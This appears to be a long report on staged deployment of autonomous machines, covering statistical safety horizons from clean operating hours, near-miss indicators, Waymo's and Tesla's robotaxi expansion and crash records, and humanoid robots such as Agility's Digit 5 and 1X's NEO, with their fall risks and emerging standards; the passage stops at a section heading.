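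Adding robots uses up the horizon faster. After 1,600 clean hours, the owner with 82% confidence can plan for another 1,600. One robot working 40 hours a week would take 40 weeks to use them, but twelve would take just over three. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company that runs five vehicles for two years with no mishaps can be confident about the same five for another ten years. If it starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon is about 15 months.

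The method does not justify the first stage, because before any operation the guarantee is only $P$. For the warehouse owner that would be 82%, below the required 95%.

The method also depends heavily on the choice of $P$. An owner who starts at 82% accepts up to an 18% chance that the robot has a dangerous fault that will eventually emerge, however gradually the stages grow. The attendants bear that risk if the owner was overconfident. Someone outside the project should therefore question the number before the trial begins, and the owner should improve the evidence behind it as the trial goes on. If a mishap occurs, the assumption of no fault has failed and the calculation no longer supports further operation.

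Bishop and colleagues think that a belief in zero faults could be reasonable for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for the complex learned software in a car on public roads. For such cars they suggest a weaker belief that can support a short trial. In their example, the developer is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no mishap in each step. One car could drive for a month, then three cars the next month and nine the month after. This schedule works for about the first million kilometres, over which even a car at the assumed limit would have only a 1% chance of an accident.

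### When past hours stop counting

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the recorded past. The first requirement is that the software stays the same.

The conditions also have to stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that has driven through a winter and continues into summer on the same roads. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because it brings fewer difficult situations. On that basis, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 new summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

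A move from trained workers to children goes in the other direction, since the owner has good reason to think that the new conditions are worse. A child may run at the robot, crawl under its arm or lie down in front of it to see what happens. Let $p_w$ be the probability of a contact in an encounter with a worker and $p_c$ the probability with a child. If a fraction $c$ of encounters at an open day involve children, the overall probability is

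$$p = (1-c)\,p_w + c\,p_c$$

After 10,000 clean encounters with workers, $p_w$ is probably below 0.03%, but the record puts no limit on $p_c$. If 5% of encounters at the open day are with children, the highest overall rate consistent with the record is about 5%, nearly 170 times the limit for workers. The owner may have other reasons for optimism, such as scanner tests with child-sized dummies, but the safety argument would then depend on those tests, not the 10,000 encounters.

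The same problem can occur within a single workplace. If 9,700 of the encounters were with people standing up and 300 with people crouching, the limit is 0.03% for the first group and 1% for the second. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes separate failure probabilities for different situations, which would keep a large number of easy encounters from obscuring how few hard ones there were.

Independence is difficult to achieve with a fleet. If twelve robots each run for 250 hours in varied conditions, the owner can reasonably pool the results as 3,000 robot-hours. But suppose the trial takes place in June, and the robots' scanners fail when low winter sun comes through the loading door. All twelve robots share the flaw, but none has encountered that light, so the 3,000 hours contain no evidence about it. On the first bright afternoon in December, several robots could fail within minutes of each other.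 A fleet that averages one contact a year might have none for several years and then several in one day.

Finally, someone has to report every event. If attendants report only half of the light contacts, a 200-hour log with no contacts is consistent with contacts as often as every 33 hours, instead of every 67. Human benchmarks also leave out unreported events. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that allow for them, which raise the American rates from 77 to 103 injuries and from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A company that logs every scrape will look worse than it should if it is compared with the reported figures.

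The detail of each report matters as well. Four "detection errors" in a log could be four needless stops or four people the robot failed to detect. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors using records without this distinction can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

### Near misses and other leading indicators

Because injuries are rare, owners also look for more frequent events that might predict them. Safety researchers call injuries and crashes lagging indicators, since they measure harm that has already happened. Near misses and supervisor interventions are leading indicators. The usual diagram is a pyramid, with a few deaths at the top, more injuries and damage below, and far more near misses at the bottom.

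*How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes two common ways to measure a near miss. Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed course. If a worker and a robot are 3 metres apart and move towards each other, the worker at 1.2 metres per second and the robot at 0.3, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. Post-encroachment time applies to crossing paths and is the time between one party leaving the crossing point and the other arriving. If the worker clears the end of an aisle 0.8 seconds before the robot reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

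The best evidence that such events predict harm comes from roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking detected through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking had higher crash rates, even after allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. But the estimated effect was more than ten times as large in Virginia as in California, so a formula from one state would give badly wrong predictions in the other. The braking data were also recent, while the crashes went back a decade. The study therefore supports using hard braking to find dangerous places, but it doesn't show that crashes fall when hard braking does.

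*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. Many encounters with a time-to-collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers don't agree on the threshold at which an encounter becomes dangerous.

Comparable evidence for robots working among people is hard to find. The warehouse owner might record 20 close passes in 200 hours, but would have to guess how many close passes lead to one injury. If there is one injury per 1,000 close passes, the owner should expect one in 10,000 hours, and if there is one per 100, one in 1,000 hours. Until someone measures that ratio for this kind of robot, a low count of close passes cannot justify a new stage by itself.

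Li and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid substitute measure. It should have similar causes to the harm it stands in for, and the two should rise and fall together. Close passes in a warehouse may fail the first condition. Many happen because a worker squeezes past a stopped robot, while the injury the owner most fears would happen because the scanner missed someone. A robot that counts close passes with its own scanner will also leave out the people it failed to detect, so the count should come from a separate camera. Counts of hard stops can mislead too, because gentler braking would reduce them but could also make the robot stop too late.

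Near misses are more useful for comparing one stage with the next. If close passes rise from 20 to 45 in the same number of hours after the speed limit goes up, the increase is unlikely to be chance, and the owner can restore the old limit before anyone gets hurt. A company with enough operating experience can also check whether its indicators work. Waymo includes near collisions in its predicted crash rates, and Favarò and colleagues describe comparing predictions made before a release with what then happens on the road. The warehouse owner can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down how many close passes and protective stops to expect before each stage begins. If the count is far from the forecast in either direction, the owner doesn't yet understand the robot well enough to make the next stage longer.

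## How have driverless taxis been given more authority?

Driverless taxis have the longest record of any learned controller working among the public. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, among people most of whom had never agreed to take part. The company, which began as a Google project in 2009, gave its cars full control in a small area and then enlarged the area. Tesla, by contrast, first let its software drive almost anywhere under its customers' supervision and is now removing the supervision.

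### Waymo's steps

Waymo's early tests had a trained safety driver behind the wheel. These were the main steps after that:

| Date | Place | Limit lifted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Phoenix suburbs | Selected members of the public could ride, with a safety driver |
| November 2017 | Phoenix suburbs | Some test cars drove with nobody behind the wheel |
| October 2020 | Phoenix | Anyone could ride without a driver |
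| 2022 | San Francisco | Employees, then selected riders, could ride without a driver |
| August 2023 | San Francisco | Waymo could charge for driverless rides at any hour |
| November 2025 | Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco area | Public riders could use motorways |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | The public service reached 14 cities |

Waymo still follows a shorter version of this sequence in each new city. Employees ride without a driver first, then people from a waiting list, then anyone with the app. In Dallas and Houston, the waiting-list stage lasted about six months. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that employees would soon start driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Eight weeks later, it began opening three of those cities to the public (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In Phoenix, the same progression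 took almost three years. In October, the company enlarged five of its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Shorter stages make sense if most of the evidence from one city applies in the next. Evidence about braking for pedestrians probably does, but evidence about weather may not. Denver gets regular snow, and a September opening can't test how the taxis drive in it.

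Waymo treats motorways as a separate step. A car at 105 kilometres per hour has about seven times the kinetic energy it has at 40, and stopping in its lane is no longer safe. Employees rode on Phoenix motorways for 22 months before the public could. In Dallas, Waymo describes driverless motorway testing as the last step before offering those routes to riders. Waymo also moves a new type of vehicle back a stage. In July 2026, its Hyundai cars had a specialist on board, although the same generation of its driving system already worked without one in other vehicles.

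### Permission from two agencies in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo needed six permissions, which took nine years to collect:

| Permission | Agency | Waymo received it |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a driver | DMV | 2014 |
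| Test without a driver | DMV | October 2018 |
| Offer a service to the public | DMV | September 2021 |
| Charge for rides with a driver | CPUC | February 2022 |
| Give free rides without a driver | CPUC | November 2022 |
| Charge for rides without a driver | CPUC | August 2023 |

The DMV's permits also describe an operating domain. Waymo's 2021 permit covered parts of two counties, roads with limits up to 65 miles per hour, and driving in rain and light fog. The CPUC approved paid driverless rides for both Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, on the same day in 2023. San Francisco officials objected but had no veto. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits ten weeks after the approval.

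A permit can cover a much larger area than the company is ready to serve. In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The DMV had approved the same areas the year before. Waymo said it would expand into them gradually (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The pace now depends mostly on Waymo's own safety case and its twelve release criteria.

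Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. The state DMV's draft rules from 2025 would require 50,000 miles of testing before a company could move up a stage. That would screen out only very poor systems. At the injury rate Waymo uses for human drivers, an average human driver has about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

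Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, so a British city would have the veto that San Francisco lacked. The government plans to bring the full system into force in late 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then. London is one of the first two European cities where Waymo plans to operate.

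The British standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also harder to test. Waymo explains that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It calculates this in four steps:

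1. It takes police crash records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the fair comparison for a single company's fleet.
3. It raises the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
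4. It weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there.

The last step can be written as

$$B = \sum_i w_i\, b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a taxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 5.2. Without this correction the fleet would look worse than it is, but the result now depends on good local data.

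The results through June 2026, in crashes per million miles, are:

| | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, benchmark | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
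| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%.

Waymo's percentages imply that the 95% figure is based on only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived, so even one late report could shift the estimate.

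Waymo's cars do best at junctions, where human drivers make their most serious mistakes. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, against 404 for the benchmark. Their 88 rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark and make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The rear-end figures don't separate crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit, which a driver can do less to prevent.

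An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, which makes the injury figures look slightly better. But airbag deployments in any of the vehicles, which happen whether or not anyone is aboard, also fell by 82%, so empty taxis probably don't explain much of the drop in injuries. The comparison could also be distorted if the taxis and human drivers are on the road at different hours, because crash rates are higher late at night and Waymo has no human mileage data by time of day.

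### The Insurance Institute's count

Waymo wrote its own benchmark, so an outside analysis is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* uses crash reports that companies sent to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from 2021 to 2024.

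Those reports include scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes when the automation was not engaged. Of the 736 crashes that remained, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22%, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no driver.

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Its rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The 68% depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to exclude, but even if they had wrongly excluded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower.

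The results varied by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The two studies cover different years, and IIHS's city figures include minor crashes, so both could be right. Still, the San Francisco benchmark is the best place to start checking Waymo's 82%, because the city has 30% of Waymo's miles but supplies more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark.

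IIHS could not calculate a rate for any company other than Waymo, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Deaths and new cities

Kalra and Paddock called for 275 million miles of driving without a death. Waymo has now driven almost that far, 271 million miles, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271 million miles, and a difference of one or two from that number could easily be chance. Waymo says it hasn't driven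 enough miles for a meaningful comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. It would be a weaker reason on motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a comparison.

The method from the previous section shows how soon a new city can provide its own evidence. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without one would suggest that driverless taxis have a lower rate. For serious-injury crashes, the taxis would need about 14 million miles without one. In Atlanta, they have driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, but average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of doing the same.

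The first year in a new city therefore depends on evidence from older cities, and none of the five in the comparison gets much snow. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it describes Waymo's past releases better than its next one. Crash counts also miss some dangerous behaviour. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether a software fix had stopped the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses.

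### Tesla's route through its customers

Tesla calls its driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, but the customer must watch constantly and take over when needed. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.28 million active subscriptions and describes plans to eventually allow unsupervised driving in both its taxis and customers' cars.

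In June 2025 Tesla started a taxi service in Austin with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor. Texas did not require a permit for driverless cars at the time. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026 and offered driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April. By late July it had added Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026). In the San Francisco area its cars still had a safety driver, and the service ran under a permit for ordinary hired cars.

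On 3 September Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit will examine how much Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

How much supervision Tesla has removed is disputed. Electrek (2026) wrote in April that staff outside the car often supervised the "unsupervised" rides. Remote staff can also drive the cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of NHTSA records, found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, usually after the car had stopped or could not proceed. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describe no such crash.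 Waymo's remote staff give the car information, and the car keeps control.

Motorhead counts 43 crashes of Tesla's taxis from July 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 24 happened without a monitor, over nearly 2 million driverless miles. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster. Tesla had driven only 380,000 driverless miles by 22 July, so crashes per mile seem to have roughly halved, although Motorhead interprets the rise in crashes as declining safety.

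The Cybercab's early record is also easy to misread. It crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports that four of these crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. The two that injured people happened in high-speed tests with a driver.

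Tesla has claimed more than its record supports. In July its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors there had been "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles, and said this showed that cameras alone are enough for safe driving. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026) does not define "notable". Even with no injuries, that distance is consistent with a rate of nearly 8 injury crashes per million miles, twice Waymo's human benchmark. The later record of 2 million miles is more informative. If the one driverless injury crash that Motorhead describes is the only one in that distance, the rate is probably below 2.4 per million. That would be lower than the benchmark for Austin, although nobody has adjusted the benchmark for where Tesla drives, and Tesla's rate could still be more than three times Waymo's.

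### Two arguments about the order of steps

Tesla's case is mainly about scale. Its customers pay for the cars and supervise them on many kinds of roads, which gives the company examples of rare situations to train on. Cameras also cost less than Waymo's mix of cameras, radar and laser scanners. Elluswamy expects the time needed to launch in a new city to approach zero and wants Tesla to operate across whole states at once.

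Supervised miles are weak evidence that the software is safe, because a software mistake doesn't appear in the crash record if the customer brakes in time. Customers are also untrained supervisors, and IIHS warns that many trust such systems too much. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in crashes where Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly on. This doesn't establish that the software caused the deaths, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to tell.

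Waymo argues that each driverless mile tests the decision to deploy the car, and that a release process with good results in one city deserves more confidence in the next. It rejects waiting for perfection, citing a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

Waymo's order produces better evidence. Its cars had the same authority in the first small area as they have in the larger ones, so the early results are directly relevant to the later decisions. When Tesla moves from customers' cars to driverless taxis, it changes the most important condition, the person watching, and has to start collecting the relevant evidence almost from zero. Its slow start in 2026 is therefore reassuring. In January the company planned to add seven metropolitan areas by the end of June, but by then it had added two. The Standard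 reports that an analyst asked in July why the fleet was still only in the dozens. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the company was balancing growth against safety. Outsiders could check that balance if Tesla published its driverless mileage for each city, as Waymo does.

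## How are humanoid robots leaving their fenced cells?

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage than driverless taxis. The American company Agility Robotics makes a two-legged robot called Digit, which has carried boxes for paying customers since 2024. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that every Digit in the field works behind physical barriers. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Other companies are selling lighter humanoids to households, where the robots work without barriers from the start.

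### Why cutting the power is dangerous

A legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it collapses if an emergency stop cuts its power. If its mass is $m$ and its centre of mass drops by a height $h$, the fall releases

$$E = mgh$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 65-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, this comes to about 570 joules. Digit 5 is about twice as heavy. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, gives its weight as 284 pounds, or 129 kilograms, so the same drop would release about 1,140 joules.

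Suppose a humanoid 1.8 metres tall topples stiffly, like a plank. Its head reaches the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7.3 \text{ metres per second}$$

where $L$ is its height. If it starts from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds. A bystander who needs 0.7 seconds to react has time to walk less than a metre, and anyone within 1.8 metres could be hit. In the warehouse's 2-metre aisle, nobody beside the robot would be out of range. A real robot would probably fold at the knees, so these figures are close to a worst case.

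The robot may also be carrying a load. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), which would release about 330 joules in a fall of 1.5 metres. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* adds that the impact could damage the lithium battery and start a fire.

Engineers therefore use a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest and then cuts the power. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit's motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over. This works if the robot has chosen a bad route, but not if the fault is in its balance control. If a trained network does the balancing, the safety function depends on that network, even if a conventional circuit triggers the stop.

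### How Digit gained its protections

Agility's researchers originally built robots for their own use, and they write that safety was far from a priority. That changed when they began selling to industry. They then added these protections:

| Protection | What it added | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Remote emergency stop | A person could shut the robot down from a distance | Someone had to notice the problem in time |
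| External safety controller | A separate device could command the robot | The robot fell if communication failed |
| Onboard safety controller | A dedicated industrial computer could step in when the main software made a bad decision | The robot still needed a way to stop without falling |
| Category 1 stop | The robot could stop under control, even after losing its link | The stop needs working balance control |
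| Control pendant | The customer's staff could intervene on site | Staff have to be watching |
| Barriers | Staff stay out of reach | The robot can't share a job or an aisle with people |

Stopping a machine when it loses the link to its external safety controller is normally good practice, but it made a two-legged robot fall. The fix was to put the safety controller on the robot and give the robot a controlled way to stop.

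Barriers take up a lot of space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If those figures are in feet, 150 enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. Customers also have a financial reason to want the barriers gone. The logistics company GXO, which runs the best-documented site using Agility's Digit robots, has not yet made a return on its humanoids, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

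### What changes with Digit 5

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. Cooperative safety is the industry's term for a robot working in the same area as people, at a safe distance and without fences. Cooperative safety resembles speed and separation monitoring more than power and force limiting, because the robot is supposed to avoid contact.

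When Digit 5 detects someone nearby, it can stop, move out of the way or sit down. Sitting is a sensible safe state for a legged robot because it lowers the centre of mass, and halving that height halves the energy of any later fall. The robot warns people with lights and sounds before it moves, and an independent safety controller backs up its main software.

The biggest change is that detecting people becomes a safety function that relies on learned software. Agility plans to run this function on an NVIDIA IGX Thor computer on board the robot. NVIDIA's safety software for the IGX platform is in early access for registered developers. Agility is also helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification for AI in safety functions. The company argues that makers should measure how often their models fail and keep checking after deployment. That is the right standard for Digit 5, but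 Agility's account doesn't include a miss rate for its detector.

Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. A second article by Koetsier, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a pendant for stopping a robot and systems that give it information from beyond its own sensors. A wall camera could detect a worker hidden from the robot by a pallet. It would help less when the robot fails to recognise a worker in view, because the camera's detector would likely fail too if both were trained on similar images.

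Digit v5's release schedule seems to have moved. In August, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that early units would reach customers in December 2026 and that broader deployment would follow after Agility had gathered safety data. Agility now plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability at the end of that year.

### What 65,000 hours behind barriers can support

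Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours and nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies, drawing on Agility's stock market filing, describes the nine as "committed" facilities and treats only one deployment as confirmed by the customer, at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Agility's Digit robot has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes there since 2024. Counts also conflict for the American plants of the parts maker Schaeffler, which has reported three Digits there, while Agility's slides list eight.

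The hours come from earlier models working behind barriers. They are useful evidence about walking, lifting and staying upright, but very weak evidence about detecting people, because the barriers kept staff safe whether or not the robot detected anyone.

Even the evidence about falls is limited. Agility doesn't appear to have published how often Digit falls. If it had never fallen in 65,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one fall in about 21,700 hours, by the calculation used earlier for clean records. Agility's $300 million order covers 1,000 robots, and Agility expects each to work up to 20 hours a day, or up to 20,000 robot-hours a day in total. A perfect record would therefore be consistent with roughly one fall a day across the fleet. The new robot also has redesigned legs, so some of the old hours may not apply to it.

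Agility has built about ten Digit 5 robots. Nobody has shown in regular service how reliably they detect a crouching or half-hidden worker, how often they stop unnecessarily, or whether they can sit down in time with a full load. A robot maker interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* says the company has solved the hard problem of cooperative safety, but the interview predates Digit 5's introduction. The first customers would be wise to treat early access like stage 2 of the warehouse plan, with a closed aisle, a trained attendant and a light load.

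Whether the job needs legs also matters. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. A warehouse with flat floors and no steps may lose very little by choosing a wheeled robot that can safely stand still without power.

### Standards for machines that can fall

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, supplies the contact and distance limits described earlier. But it was written with robot arms in mind and does not cover a machine that collapses when it loses power. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International calls stability the "#1 Humanoid Safety Concern". Prather adds that existing standards do not account for untrained users or the expectations that a human-like machine creates. For example, a worker may assume that a robot facing them has noticed them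 when its cameras have not detected anyone.

ISO is preparing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged and four-legged robots and some that balance on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It doesn't cover homes, or robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

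As of June 2026, ISO had begun consultation on the committee draft, which still needed a wider vote and final approval. Prather told Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, to expect finished humanoid standards 18 to 36 months after September 2025, which means between March 2027 and September 2028. Early customers may therefore receive Digit 5 before the standard exists. An American technical report, TR R15.108, is meant to provide non-binding guidance on falls in the meantime.

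Experts from Agility and Boston Dynamics, another maker of legged robots, help lead the ISO working group. They know better than most how these robots fail, but they have an interest in requirements their own robots can meet. Customers and worker representatives should therefore read the draft closely.

China's industry ministry took a broader approach on 28 February 2026, when it released a national framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, known as HEIS. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop it. Its six parts cover terminology, computing and AI models, components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications. It also defines five levels of robot intelligence.

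Robot Today notes that a Chinese grade applies to the robot wherever it works, whereas ISO and the American standards require a new assessment for each application. A grade could help a buyer compare robots, but it is a poor basis for letting one work near people, because a robot that is safe carrying empty boxes may be dangerous carrying glass, and a more intelligent robot can attempt more dangerous jobs. The difference will matter abroad, since an HSBC analyst cited by Nexithon Technologies expects China to ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025.

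### Factories first, or homes now?

Agility wants to move from factories and warehouses to staff-only areas of hospitals and shops, then to places where robots meet the public, and only later to homes. Diez believes "that the path to getting to the home is through industry". In a factory, Agility can make assumptions about the people and the space and then check them. Each step should also provide operating experience for the next.

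This order also suits Agility's business, since its customers are industrial, but the argument has merit because factory owners can train staff, close an aisle and keep an engineer on site. Agility also argues that companies whose demonstration robots bump into people have not prioritised safety. That is a competitor's judgement, and a single video can't establish it.

The Norwegian-American company 1X is taking its NEO humanoid directly into homes. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, repeats the maker's figures, including a weight of about 30 kilograms, a height of 1.68 metres and a soft polymer body under a washable cover. If NEO's centre of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, the fall releases about 250 joules, roughly a fifth of Digit 5's figure. Keeping impact energy low also protected astronauts from Astrobee, but NEO's fall would still release 11 times Astrobee's maximum.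 The soft cover also doesn't protect people from a knife or hot pan in NEO's hand, and 1X claims NEO can lift up to 70 kilograms.

Much of NEO's work still depends on people. 1X plans for the robot to do familiar chores alone and for remote operators to guide it through those it hasn't learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in October 2025, an operator controlled everything it did, and it took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes impressive hands with touch sensing and force control, but concludes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

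It is hard to tell how many homes have a NEO, 1X's humanoid robot. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that NEO would arrive in American homes late in the year, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would steer it at first. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported in October that NEO was on sale but worked under an operator wearing a virtual reality headset. Mchunu's review from the same month still described it as available for pre-order. 1X doesn't seem to have published hours in homes, operator interventions or injuries, so a lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence that the robot is safe.

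Remote operators add judgement that the learned controller lacks, but they depend on a radio link and on what the cameras show. Losing the link is most dangerous if the robot is holding something. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a task while holding a full container still has to put it down safely. The operator can also see inside the home. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba robot vacuum that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

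Hours under remote control also provide evidence mostly about the operators' performance, so 1X will face Tesla's problem if it gradually lets the network do more.

The best argument for entering homes early is that factories can't supply some of the evidence. Time among trained workers won't show how a robot responds when a toddler grabs its leg. The evidence that carries over from factories is mostly about the machine itself, such as whether its controlled stop works and how often it falls. A reasonable first home stage would use a light robot in the homes of adult volunteers, with an operator in control and a short list of permitted chores. Selling to anyone who can pay skips that stage, because the maker no longer chooses who will be near the robot.

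### The dispute at Figure

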